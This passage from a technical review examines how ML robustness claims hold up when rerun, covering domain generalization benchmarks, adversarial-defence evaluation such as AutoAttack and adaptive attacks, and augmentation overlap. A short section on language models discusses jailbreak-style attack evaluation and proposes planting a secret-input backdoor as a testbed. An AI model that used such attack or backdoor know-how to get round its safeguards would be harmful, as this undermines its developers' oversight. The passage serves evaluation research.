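IGA is an invariance method that aligns gradients across domains. With training-domain selection and the strongest correlation, it beats ERM by almost 0.1 but remains below the 0.5 expected from guessing. IRM scored 0.347. These results are good evidence for the second explanation, because a much better rule existed and the methods didn't find it.

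The right half of the table shows that model selection was part of the problem. Here the researchers chose models using a fourth group of patients, for whom the column matched the outcome half the time. This raised ERM's score by 0.37 with the same training objective, almost four times the largest gain from changing the method. But it used information about the shift that a hospital might not have, and the best method still scored about 0.14 lower than a model could by ignoring the column.

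In another experiment, they removed patients so that men in the sample died far more often than women in the training regions (80% against 5% in the Midwest, for example), and women died far more often than men in the South. Adding gender as an input lowered ERM's score from 0.766 to 0.652 and group DRO's from 0.776 to 0.657. The first explanation is more convincing here. Group DRO used the regions as its groups, and no mixture of the three training regions makes women more likely to die than men. IRM's assumption also fails somewhat, because removing patients changed the overall death rate to between 32% and 45%, depending on the region, so even a vital sign with the same medical meaning everywhere relates differently to the probability of death.

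### Balancing the groups

Groups defined by gender and outcome would have suited that experiment better. With such labels, a researcher can also use a simpler method than group DRO, which is to draw training examples equally often from every group and then use ERM. In the shape-and-colour example, this makes colour match the label half the time, so ERM follows shape and gets 75%, the same as group DRO with those groups.

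Results on real datasets are similar. In reruns by Bell and colleagues, ERM with balanced sampling did about as well as group DRO. On Waterbirds, both had worst-group accuracy about 25 points higher than Sagawa and colleagues reported for ordinary ERM under a different protocol, so most of the improvement there seems to come from using group labels rather than from group DRO's more complicated objective. ERM with balanced sampling should therefore be the baseline for other methods that use group labels.

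The smallest group in the Waterbirds training data has 56 pictures, so balancing the groups by reducing each to that size leaves only 224 of 4,795 pictures. Repeating the 56 pictures instead keeps all the data, but a large network may memorize them. Balancing also can't help with a combination that never occurs in training, such as bulldogs on mountains in Spawrious.

### MMDG-Bench

The largest recent rerun covers models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, introduced MMDG-Bench, which compares nine methods, including ERM, on six datasets. They trained 7,402 networks for 95 combinations of training and test domains. The datasets cover three tasks:

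- **Recognizing actions.** EPIC-Kitchens has clips of eight actions filmed in three kitchens. HAC has seven actions performed by humans, animals and cartoon characters. Both provide video, audio and optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves.
- **Diagnosing motor faults.** The model identifies one of six motor conditions from vibration and sound, at four rotation speeds.
- **Judging sentiment.** Three collections of video clips, two in English and one in Chinese, provide text, sound and facial features.

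All methods used the same data splits, networks and optimizer. For each method and dataset, the researchers tried the default hyperparameters and ten random settings. They selected one setting by training-domain validation and averaged the results over three random seeds. In the abstract, they conclude that specialized methods offer "only marginal improvements" over ERM and that no single method consistently outperforms the others.

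The main results for training on several domains are more favourable to the specialized methods. In the table, the oracle is a model trained on data from the test domain, and the last column covers only one method, MOOSA.

| Accuracy (%) | ERM | Best method | Oracle | Best gain over ERM | MOOSA's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchens, video and audio | 59.78 | 64.87 (MBCD) | 71.05 | 5.09 | 3.98 |
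| Kitchens, video and flow | 62.88 | 67.20 (MBCD) | 75.58 | 4.32 | 2.43 |
| Kitchens, audio and flow | 57.32 | 62.95 (MOOSA) | 69.17 | 5.63 | 5.63 |
| Kitchens, all three | 63.02 | 68.09 (SimMMDG) | 74.54 | 5.07 | 4.49 |
| HAC, video and audio | 68.93 | 70.95 (MOOSA) | 92.81 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| HAC, video and flow | 68.11 | 71.29 (MOOSA) | 91.95 | 3.18 | 3.18 |
| HAC, audio and flow | 55.60 | 58.79 (MBCD) | 80.26 | 3.19 | 1.91 |
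| HAC, all three | 67.89 | 71.41 (CMRF) | 91.67 | 3.52 | 2.28 |
| Motor faults | 69.90 | 78.23 (MOOSA) | 99.87 | 8.33 | 8.33 |
| Sentiment | 65.63 | 66.60 (MOOSA) | 75.22 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

"Marginal" fits the sentiment result, but it is an odd word for a gain of eight points on motor faults or five on the kitchens, where the best method with video and audio closes 45% of the gap to the oracle. By contrast, no method in DomainBed beat ERM by more than a point on average. ERM is also rarely competitive here. It has the lowest average in six of the eight action-recognition rows, and specialized methods beat it in 71 of the table's 80 comparisons. These comparisons aren't independent, since eight of the ten rows come from two datasets, but we would expect a more even split if the methods were no better than ERM.

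The best method varies by row, but MOOSA comes first in five rows and beats ERM in all ten, by 3.5 points on average. CMRF and JAT also beat ERM in every row. Someone who had only the results for action recognition, the benchmark's most popular task, would have chosen MBCD, which has the best average on both datasets. But MBCD scores below ERM by 0.8 points on motor faults and 3.3 on sentiment.

### How much of the gain comes from the methods

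On HAC with video and audio, MOOSA leads ERM by 2.02 points. Dong and colleagues call this comparable to the standard deviations between seeds, which are 1.26 for MOOSA and 1.59 for ERM, but that comparison understates how certain the lead is. The standard deviations describe single runs, whereas the accuracies are averages of three. Each standard deviation is also an average over the three test domains, which overstates the variation of the average accuracy if the runs are independent. With both corrections, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points, so the lead is nearly three standard errors. MOOSA also ranked first or second with every seed, and ERM between fifth and seventh. The gain is small but probably real for these networks.

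Tuning may have favoured the specialized methods. The published search ranges cover only settings specific to each method, such as the weight of an extra loss term. They omit the learning rate and list nothing for ERM. Each specialized method could therefore choose among eleven configurations, while ERM apparently had no settings to tune. This difference could inflate the gains over ERM, although Dong and colleagues argue that limited tuning affects all methods symmetrically. ERM++, a version of ERM, suggests that tuning the baseline can matter a lot. Zhu and colleagues quote Teterwak and colleagues (2025) as reporting that additional tuning put ERM++ ahead of all recent leading methods on DomainBed. Similar tuning could narrow the gaps in MMDG-Bench, though it would have to be very effective to remove eight points.

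Dong and colleagues repeated the video-and-audio tests for five methods with transformers instead of convolutional networks. The results are the strongest evidence for the description "marginal".

| Accuracy (%) | Kitchens, convolutional | Kitchens, transformer | HAC, convolutional | HAC, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.78 | 56.01 | 68.93 | 74.73 |
| SimMMDG | 63.44 | 55.84 | 70.81 | 74.87 |
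| MOOSA | 63.76 | 54.94 | 70.95 | 73.81 |
| JAT | 62.98 | 56.05 | 69.75 | 76.23 |
| MBCD | 64.87 | 56.70 | 70.17 | 73.46 |

With transformers, the best gain over ERM on the kitchens falls from 5.09 points to 0.69, and MOOSA's advantage disappears on both datasets. The original gains therefore depend on something about the convolutional networks. They still matter on the kitchens, where convolutional networks are the better choice and MBCD adds five points. On HAC, however, ERM with transformers beats every specialized method with convolutional networks, so someone choosing a system for HAC should pay more attention to the network than to the training method.

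It is also unclear how much invariance contributes to these gains. JAT is closest to the other methods in this section, because it trains features that a second network can't use to tell the domains apart. Its gains range from 0.5 to 4.1 points and average 1.9. The larger gains of MOOSA and MBCD probably have other sources. MOOSA adds auxiliary tasks, such as predicting one kind of input from another. MBCD randomly drops inputs during training and learns from a running average of its own weights. Weight averaging also helped ordinary models in the Office-Home rerun in the previous section. An ablation that adds each of these techniques to ERM in turn would show whether the gains require anything specific to domain shift.

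The gains do seem to hold under a shift that the methods weren't designed for. With defocused video on HAC, all methods lose 8 to 13 points. SimMMDG falls from second place to seventh, but MOOSA stays first, and its lead over ERM is 2.08 points, almost the same as on clean video.

### The remaining gap and the value of more domains

In the first kitchen, with video and audio, ERM reached 57.5% accuracy, close to the oracle's 60.2%, so no method had much room to improve. In the second, ERM reached 61.2%, MBCD 69.6% and the oracle 76.1%. This difference is lost when results are averaged over kitchens.

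But the oracle isn't an upper limit, because it learns only from the test domain's own clips. On HAC's human videos it gets 92.8%, while a large CLIP model trained without any HAC data gets 93.8%. Averaged over HAC's three domains, CLIP gets 91.1% and the best specialized method using video and audio gets 71.0%. So the third explanation is clearly false for HAC as a whole, though closing the gap took far more outside data. On the kitchens, the best of the general models tested got only 39.7%, well below ERM.

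Dong and colleagues advise practitioners to prioritize diverse training domains over the choice of algorithm. Training on several domains instead of one improves ERM by 8.5 points on the kitchens, 7.4 on HAC (both with video and audio) and 27.3 on motor faults, more than the best specialized method adds in each case. The advice is sensible, but the comparison changes the amount of data as well as its diversity. For motor faults it also adds two domains, although their conclusion mentions adding only one.

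The motor results suggest that similarity matters as well as diversity. These are ERM's accuracies.

| Test domain | Best single training domain | All three other domains |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | 50.0 (D2) | 42.3 |
| D2 | 58.3 (D3) | 83.9 |
| D3 | 74.3 (D4) | 76.3 |
| D4 | 80.2 (D3) | 77.2 |

The domains are four rotation speeds, presumably in increasing order. For the slowest and fastest motors, training only on the nearest speed works better than training on all three other speeds. Much of the 27-point average gain therefore comes from avoiding a badly matched source. A model trained on D1 alone gets 4.9% on D4, far below the 17% expected from guessing among six equally common conditions. This is hard to explain by noise and suggests that some signals indicate one fault at one speed and a different fault at another.

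### When pooling is hard to beat

In such a case, no rule that sees only the signals can be right at every speed. Zhu and colleagues study this situation under the name *posterior drift*, which means that the best prediction for the same input varies substantially between domains. It is a form of concept shift. They compare ordinary ERM on pooled data with *domain-informed ERM*, which also receives a description of the domain, both in training and at test time. Write $M$ for the description, $f_{\text{pool}}$ and $f_{\text{DI}}$ for the best possible rules without and with it, and $R$ for their error rates. Then

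$$R_{\text{pool}} - R_{\text{DI}} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma(X,M)\,\mathbf{1}\{f_{\text{pool}}(X) \ne f_{\text{DI}}(X,M)\}\big],$$

where the *margin* $\gamma$ is the probability of the most likely label minus that of the second most likely, given the input and the description. Domain information therefore helps when it often changes the best prediction and the new prediction is a confident one.

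Suppose two equally large groups of people rate sentences as positive or negative. On 30% of sentences, 80% of one group say "positive" and 80% of the other say "negative". A model that isn't given the rater's group predicts half of these ratings correctly, and one that is given the group predicts 80% correctly, so overall accuracy rises by 9 points. The formula gives the same result. The margin is 0.6, and the pooled and group-specific rules give different predictions for half the ratings on those sentences, or 15% of all ratings, so the gain is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. If both groups agreed on every sentence, the group description would not improve accuracy, however different their writing styles were.

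This gives a precise reason why ERM is hard to beat on common image benchmarks. A picture of a dog has the same label whether it is a photograph or a sketch, so a single rule can be right in all domains. A flexible enough model trained on pooled data can in principle learn that rule, and knowing the domain can't improve on it. A less flexible model may still benefit from knowing the domain. The experiments roughly fit this account.

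| Task | Domain description | Pooled ERM (%) | Domain-informed ERM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment judged by different annotators | The annotator's demographic profile | 49.1 | 90.5 |
| Star ratings of Amazon reviews | 20 other reviews by the same person, without ratings | 72.2 | 73.4 |
| PACS, small DINOv2 model | A phrase such as "a pencil sketch" | 87.6 | 89.0 |
| PACS, large DINOv2 model | The same | 96.1 | 96.3 |
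| PACS, large CLIP model | The same | 98.6 | 98.6 |

The 41-point gain on annotators needs an independent check. It requires people with the same profile to agree almost perfectly on a five-point scale, which seems unlikely in a dataset with about 40% disagreement. The paper doesn't say whether the test annotators are new. If they also appear in the training data, a profile with a dozen entries could identify individual annotators, and the result would then apply to known annotators and not to a new domain. The Amazon result is smaller but more convincing, because all 1,334 test reviewers are new. Accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile also rose, from 55.1% to 56.4%. On PACS, the gains don't shrink steadily as model size increases, since the medium DINOv3 model gained 2.7 points, more than the small one.

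Domain-informed ERM uses information at test time that IRM, group DRO and CORAL don't have, so its gains aren't evidence of a better training objective, but they show that a researcher who expects posterior drift should look for a useful description of the domain before trying another penalty. For the motors, the obvious description is rotation speed, which a monitoring system could record. It could then pass the speed to the model or express vibration frequencies as multiples of it. The methods in MMDG-Bench predict from vibration and sound alone, so the 30-point gap between ERM and the oracle doesn't show how well a model given the speed would do.

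A description helps only if a model can learn from the training data how the correct label depends on it. With 1,252 training reviewers, a model can learn which writing styles go with generous ratings. Colored MNIST has two training domains, and colour usually agrees with the label in both, so no description would let a model learn that the link reverses in the third domain.

The number of domains also limits what theory can say about ERM. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, bound how far ERM can fall short of the best model of the same type, when training and test domains are random draws from one population of domains. With $n$ training domains and $m$ examples in each, the expected shortfall is at most

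$$2\mathcal{R}_{mn} + 2\mathcal{R}_n + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mn}} + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-2\delta$. The $\mathcal{R}$ terms measure how easily models of that type can fit random patterns. The bound shrinks as the number of domains grows, so with enough of them ERM comes close to the best average accuracy that its type of model allows.

Three domains are too few for this guarantee to be useful. At 90% confidence, the last term alone is about 1.57, which is more than the maximum possible error rate of 1. The term falls below ten percentage points only with about 740 domains. With one domain for each reviewer in the Amazon training set, it is 7.7 points, and the other terms add to that. The bound is therefore too loose to prove that ERM was near the best achievable on PACS or in MMDG-Bench. It also concerns the average over a population of domains,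 so it doesn't cover a test domain chosen to reverse a correlation, which isn't a random draw from the population that produced the training domains.

Li and colleagues conclude from the bound that designers who claim on theoretical grounds that their method is better than ERM should either prove that it approaches the best model faster as domains are added, or show that its models extrapolate to new domains because of a stated assumption about how the data arise. They also suspect that many methods help or hurt mainly by making the model simpler or more complex, whatever their stated mechanism. A researcher can check this in a rerun by adding an ERM baseline with equally well-tuned regularization, such as a penalty on large weights. If that baseline matches the new method, the gain isn't evidence for the causal assumption.

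## Rerunning adversarial defences

Researchers rerun an invariance method by measuring its accuracy on a fixed set of test pictures. Rerunning an adversarial defence also requires them to search for harmful alterations of each picture, and a poor search makes the defence look better than it is.

### An attack gives only an upper bound

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test pictures that a model classifies correctly under every alteration in the allowed set $B$. An attack $a$ tries only some of these alterations, so the accuracy it leaves can't be lower than the true value:

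$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_{\delta \in B} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]}_{\text{robust accuracy}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+a(x_i))=y_i\big]}_{\text{accuracy under attack}}.$$

A weak attack always makes a defence look more robust than it is, and unlike sampling error, which can go in either direction, this error doesn't shrink as test pictures are added. Suppose defence A has 40% robust accuracy and defence B has 45%, and an attack finds a harmful alteration for 80% of A's vulnerable pictures but 95% of B's. A then appears to have 52% and B about 48%, so A looks four points better when it is actually five points worse. With 10,000 test pictures, each figure has a standard error of only half a point, so the error bars would make the wrong ranking look reliable.

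Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and *certificates* give a lower bound by proving that no allowed alteration of a given picture changes the model's correct answer. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) give an example with handwritten digits. Certificates covered 93.32% of the test pictures and their attacks left 93.96% accuracy, so the network's true robust accuracy is known to within 0.64 points. But on CIFAR-10 with large alterations, defences with certificates were not yet competitive with adversarial training, so most comparisons rely on attacks alone.

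### Hidden gradients

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the picture raise the loss fastest. A defence that makes the gradient useless can stop such an attack without making the model any more robust. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) retested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The designers had all claimed robustness against a *white-box* attacker, who knows everything about the model. Seven defences relied on useless gradients. Some contained a step with no proper gradient, some added randomness, and some ran a computation so long that the gradient vanished or exploded.

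Athalye and colleagues replaced the useless gradients with approximations or averages, and kept to each paper's threat model. Six of the seven defences fell to between 0% and 9% accuracy, and the seventh kept 55%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, one of the two defences that didn't hide gradients, kept 47%.

Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs that an attack has failed for the wrong reason. A reader can often check them in a paper's own tables:

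- An attack that takes a single step does better than one that takes many.
- An attack that can't see the gradient does better than one that can.
- Random alterations succeed where the gradient-based attack fails.
- Raising the limit on alterations doesn't raise the attack's success rate.
- Some pictures survive even when there is no limit, although the attacker could then replace the whole picture.

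These signs may not catch every case.

### AutoAttack

Attacks also fail because researchers tune them badly. Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and leaves nothing to tune. Two follow the gradient and adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the predicted class, and one searches at random without gradients. A model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail.

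One of the gradient-based attacks uses a new loss that, unlike the usual one, doesn't change when all the model's class scores are multiplied by a constant. With the usual loss, such scaling can hide the gradient by accident. Suppose the correct class leads by 5 in a two-class model, which gives the wrong class a probability of 0.7%. Multiplying all scores by 10 leaves every prediction the same but lowers that probability to about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, and a computer may round the gradient to zero. On one CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% ordinary accuracy, accuracy fell to 79.7% under the attack with the usual loss and to 40.2% under the four attacks together.

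Croce and Hein tested 49 models without a random component. All but one scored lower than their papers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10 points and eight by more than 30. The remaining model's score differed from the reported one by 0.03 points. Nine randomized models also scored lower than reported. The table shows six of the 25 CIFAR-10 models they tested with a limit of exactly 8 on the change to each colour value. Each model is named after its designers.

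| Model | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Reported under attack (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 90.3 | 68.7 | 36.5 |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.8 | 66.9 | 26.9 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.7 | 62.5 | 59.5 |
| Rice, Wong and Kolter | 85.3 | 58.0 | 53.4 |
| Alayrac and colleagues | 86.5 | 56.3 | 56.0 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1 | 47.0 | 44.0 |

Under AutoAttack, five of the eight models with the highest reported accuracy scored below Mądry and colleagues' network, one of the oldest. The ranking also changed among defences that remained robust. Alayrac and colleagues' model was 1.7 points behind Rice, Wong and Kolter's in reported accuracy but 2.6 points ahead under AutoAttack. So a two-point lead over a number copied from another paper is not evidence of progress unless both papers used the same attack.

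### Attacks designed for one defence

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences. A defence can pass it and still fail against an *adaptive attack*, which is designed for that particular defence. Almost no papers on defences used adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 recent defences from three leading conferences. They circumvented all 13 with well-known techniques and reduced most to the accuracy of a baseline model.

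They found that designers often reused an attack that had beaten some earlier defence without adapting it to their own. In other cases, the attack maximized a quantity that didn't track misclassification, so even finding the maximum could have failed to fool the model. Several papers claimed that their defence was stronger when combined with adversarial training, but many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the attack used in training is weak, the model doesn't learn to resist stronger ones.

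Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so 13 failures out of 13 isn't an estimate of how often defences fail in general. But they chose the defences before knowing the results, and the designers of all but one acknowledged that the attacks worked.

One of the 13 defences replaces a standard part of the network with a function whose output jumps when its input changes slightly. Its designers reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. In Croce and Hein's tests, the attack that looks for the smallest alteration left accuracy at 79.3%, the same as without an attack, while the random search cut it to 20.4% and the four attacks together cut it to 18.5%. This pattern is the second warning sign in the list above.

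Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, but automatic attacks such as AutoAttack are still good for comparing many similar defences under equal conditions. A new kind of defence also needs an attack designed for it. Since each result is an upper bound on a defence's robust accuracy, the lowest one is always the best available.

In his 2019 keynote *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini reviewed the defences published at six conferences from 2016 to 2018. Attacks had broken all the defences from four of the conferences, most from a fifth and some from the sixth. He proposed judging progress by how much researchers learn from the work rather than by how much robustness it adds. The failed defences of 2018 were useful by that standard because they led to a better understanding of hidden gradients. The standard is sensible for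 research, but it doesn't help someone choose a model.

### Early stopping and the rise on RobustBench

Even when a gain survives strong attacks, it may not come from the new algorithm. During adversarial training, accuracy under attack can keep rising on the training pictures while it falls on new ones. *Early stopping* means ending training before this happens, or going back to a checkpoint from before it did. Rice, Wong and Kolter's network in the table used plain adversarial training with early stopping. It scored 53.4%, which is nine points above Mądry and colleagues' network and about the same as the 53.1% scored by TRADES, a well-known method that changes the training loss.

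This suggests that the choice of checkpoint can matter as much as a new loss. But Croce and Hein mostly tested networks as their designers had released them, and these may differ in size and other settings, so the results don't prove it. A fair comparison would use early stopping for every method and choose each checkpoint on separate validation images under attack, because choosing it on the test images would be oracle selection.

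RobustBench is a public leaderboard built around AutoAttack. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it covered more than 120 defence models and listed two figures for each, the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known accuracy. The second figure is needed because a later attack can reduce a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack did.

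Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, gives scores for ten CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard. The highest is 71.1%, which is 27 points above Mądry and colleagues' network, and there may be higher entries outside this sample. A few comparisons indicate where the rise came from:

- **Extra data.** In Croce and Hein's retest, the three best CIFAR-10 models with a limit of 8 all used additional training data or pretraining. The best of them was 6.1 points ahead of Rice, Wong and Kolter's network, the best without either.
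- **Larger networks.** Two entries in Talluri's list come from the same designers and year. The larger network gets 66.1% and the smaller one 63.4%.
- **New algorithms.** The similar scores of TRADES and early stopping are a reason to doubt that a new loss always adds much. They say little about the newest methods.

These differences can't be added up to explain the 27 points, because successive entries often change the data, the network and the training method together. The gain from extra data may also depend on the size of the network. Measuring each contribution would require training the same network on the same data with and without the new algorithm, then repeating this with more data and with a larger network.

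### The threat model decides which defence wins

A leaderboard ranks defences for one threat model at a time. The usual threat model on CIFAR-10 limits the change to each colour value separately. Another common one limits the overall size of the change, so an attacker can change a few values a lot. Croce and Hein tested models that three groups had trained for each of these two threat models.

| Designers | AutoAttack, limit on each value (%) | AutoAttack, limit on overall size (%) |
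|---|---|---|
| Rice, Wong and Kolter | 53.4 | 67.7 |
| Engstrom and colleagues | 49.3 | 69.2 |
| Ding and colleagues | 41.4 | 66.1 |

Rice, Wong and Kolter lead Engstrom and colleagues by about four points under the first limit but trail them by 1.6 under the second, where Ding and colleagues' 12-point deficit almost disappears.

The definition of success matters as well as the limit. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compared four definitions, each of which has to hold for every allowed alteration of a picture:

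- *Classification robustness*: the correct class keeps the highest score.
- *Strong classification robustness*: the score of the correct class stays above a fixed value, such as 0.52.
- *Standard robustness*: the model's output changes by no more than a fixed amount $\delta$.
- *Lipschitz robustness*: the output changes by no more than $L$ times the size of the alteration.

These definitions can give different results. If an alteration lowers the probability of the correct class from 51% to 49%, the predicted class may change even though the output barely changes. If it raises that probability from 51% to 91%, the predicted class stays the same even though the output changes a lot.

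By their account, augmentation is meant to produce classification robustness, and adversarial training standard robustness. Training with a *constraint loss* adds a penalty whenever the model violates a chosen definition of robustness. They trained small networks the ordinary way and with three such penalties, then tested them with a formal verifier, which checks all allowed alterations and so avoids the problem of weak attacks. The table shows the share of 200 test pictures on which each network met two of the definitions.

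| Pictures meeting the definition (%) | Ordinary training | Strong classification penalty | Standard penalty | Lipschitz penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, classification robustness | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 34.0 |
| Clothing, standard robustness | 0.5 | 1.0 | 65.8 | 100.0 |
| Traffic signs, classification robustness | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Traffic signs, standard robustness | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 97.0 |

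The network with the Lipschitz penalty is the best in every row, but the meaning of this result depends on the definition of robustness. On traffic signs, the network meets standard robustness for 97% of pictures but reliably keeps the correct class for only 4.5%. A paper could truthfully call this network verified as robust on 97% of the test pictures, but most readers would misunderstand the claim. No network met Lipschitz robustness on any picture, including the two trained for it.

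Casadio and colleagues also used a gradient-based attack to compare training methods. Adversarial training greatly improved resistance to attacks on standard and strong classification robustness, and the standard penalty helped less. Augmentation made the small networks less robust than ordinary training did, but it helped an 18-layer network. Adversarial training also reduced ordinary accuracy the most, from 92.4% to 83.5% on traffic signs.

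The exact ranking may not apply to modern networks, because the verified ones had only two layers, with 30 units in the first. But the disagreement between definitions doesn't depend on network size. The study also shows that a weak search can mislead, since random alterations almost never violated standard or strong classification robustness.

A defence may also face more than one kind of attack. Talluri describes MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Average accuracy over the attacks had improved, but accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing. Different models can score best on the two measures, as with average and worst-domain accuracy on PACS.

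The worst case is the right measure when an attacker can choose freely among the attacks. But it depends heavily on the strongest alteration in the benchmark, because any classifier fails once the alteration is large enough to erase the object. A result below random guessing is hard to interpret without knowing the limits on the size of the alterations, and doesn't by itself mean the defences are useless against weaker attacks.

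### Faults in the attacks themselves

Two papers that name the same attack may have run different tests. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) describe AttackBench, which ranks attacks instead of defences. They ran 102 attacks on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and gave every attack the same computing budget.

AttackBench scores each attack as follows:

1. Measure the network's accuracy under the attack at many limits on the alteration, which gives a curve.
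2. At each limit, take the lowest accuracy that any attack in the collection achieved. This gives a second curve, the best known bound.
3. Measure the area between the two curves and convert it to a score called *optimality*. A score of 100% means that no other attack did better at any limit.
4. Average the scores over the networks.

One of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks scored 90.9% for optimality on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such differences to details such as the loss function or the number of restarts. They also found implementations that crash or mishandle labels. Many libraries return the last alteration an attack tried, even if an earlier one worked better.

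A low optimality score shows that an implementation misses alterations that others find, but a high score doesn't prove that a bound is close to the true robust accuracy, because optimality is relative to the attacks in the collection. Before testing a new defence, researchers can check whether their attack is too weak by running it on a public network with a known result. For example, an attack that leaves the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' released network well above 44% at the usual limit is too weak to support a claim about another model.

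Talluri's review lists eight assumptions that the literature relies on without testing them. Five are relevant to reruns of image classifiers:

- A fixed set of attacks is enough to establish safety.
- Average robustness is close to worst-case robustness.
- One random draw is enough to test a randomized defence.
- TRADES gives stable results with its default settings.
- The models on a leaderboard match the published code.

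The other three concern a fast screening score, training that continues as new attacks appear, and whether AI agents that break practice defences can also break real ones.

The list is a useful set of questions, but not all of the assumptions in it are "untested". Talluri cites studies that contradict several of them, including one that found hidden gradients in TRADES under some settings and one in which a newer attack beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 models. The review has a single author, draws on only nine main sources and ranks the assumptions by judgement, so it gives little evidence of how often each assumption fails.

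Its experiments are even weaker. Talluri validated a screening test on the same leaderboard models used to tune its thresholds. One part of the test flags a model when its average gradient is large, so a model whose gradients have vanished would pass that part. The abstract also reports a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness, but in the results section that figure is the drop from the usual single threat model to the worst case. The gap between average and worst case is 11.2 points.

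### Robustness and alignment in language models

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on large language models risks repeating these mistakes on a less clearly defined problem. A test picture has one agreed label, so it is clear whether an attack on a classifier succeeded. An attack on a language model usually counts as successful if the model produces harmful text, and people disagree about what is harmful.

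Such a test therefore mixes alignment (whether the model has the intended behaviour) with robustness (whether that behaviour survives changes to the input). For example, some benchmarks treat reproducing copyrighted text as a robustness failure. A model whose developers never restricted this may do it without any attack, so its low score partly reflects a design choice.

Schwinn and colleagues recommend working on smaller problems with outcomes that are easy to check. One option is to test a single narrow behaviour, such as the use of slurs, which is much easier to detect than harm in general. Another is to train a model to withhold a key unless it receives a secret input. Researchers then know that a successful input exists and can check whether an attack has found it.

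One objection to studying small problems is that they may be too far from real systems, which also have filters and monitoring. Work on image classifiers gives some support to both sides. A simple limit on how much an attack could change colour values let researchers compare defences and expose the ones that didn't work, but models that do well within that limit can still fail when the colours or the weather change.

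## Rerunning data augmentation methods

An augmentation can raise a model's score on a corruption benchmark because its output happens to resemble the benchmark's corruptions. The score then partly measures overlap between training and test data, and the gain may not carry over to different corruptions. This matters because augmentation is still a dominant approach to corruption robustness, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026). Researchers usually guard against overlap by removing the benchmark's own corruptions from the augmentation.

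In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained each of several networks on CIFAR-10 with one simple type of transformation, blending randomly transformed copies of every picture. They then tested the networks on motion blur, which none of them had trained on. Geometric transformations clearly beat ordinary training, while colour transformations brought no gain. The geometric transformations probably helped because blending copies of a picture shifted by different amounts produces something very like a blur.

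### Measuring the overlap

To measure this resemblance, Mintun and colleagues use the last hidden layer $\hat{f}$ of a network trained with only default augmentation. They describe a transformation $t$ by the average change it causes in those features:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat{f}(t(x)) - \hat{f}(x)\big].$$

The *minimal sample distance* between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is then

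$$d_{\text{MSD}} = \min_{a \in A} \big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \big\rVert,$$

where $A$ is a large sample of transformations from the scheme (100,000 in their experiments) and $c$ is a random instance of the corruption.

Mintun and colleagues use the minimum distance because a network can learn from rare examples. Suppose 1% of a scheme's transformations match the corruption exactly and the rest all lie at one point 10 units away. The scheme's average is 9.9 units from the corruption, but its minimal sample distance is zero. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise.

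They also trained a network with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine simple transformations, and tested the networks on CIFAR-10 images altered with ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions. For 12 of the 15, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, with a maximum of 0.90 for impulse noise. It was only 0.27 for brightness, 0.33 for JPEG compression and 0.35 for pixelation, so distance is a poor guide to error on those three.

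### A benchmark of dissimilar corruptions

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. To test this, Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions and sampled 100,000 candidate sets of ten, with severities that gave an ordinary network about the same average error as ImageNet-C. They ranked the corruptions by how much each contributed to a set's distance from ImageNet-C, and kept the top ten. Without the matched difficulty, the most distant set might just have been the hardest, since heavily distorted pictures tend to be farther from ImageNet-C. They fixed the procedure before looking at any results for the augmentation methods.

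The last column below, calculated from the error rates, shows how much of each method's gain over default augmentation remained on the new set, ImageNet-C-bar.

| Augmentation | What it adds | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on new set (%) | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default only | | 58.1 | 57.7 | |
| AutoAugment | A learned mix of simple transformations | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65% |
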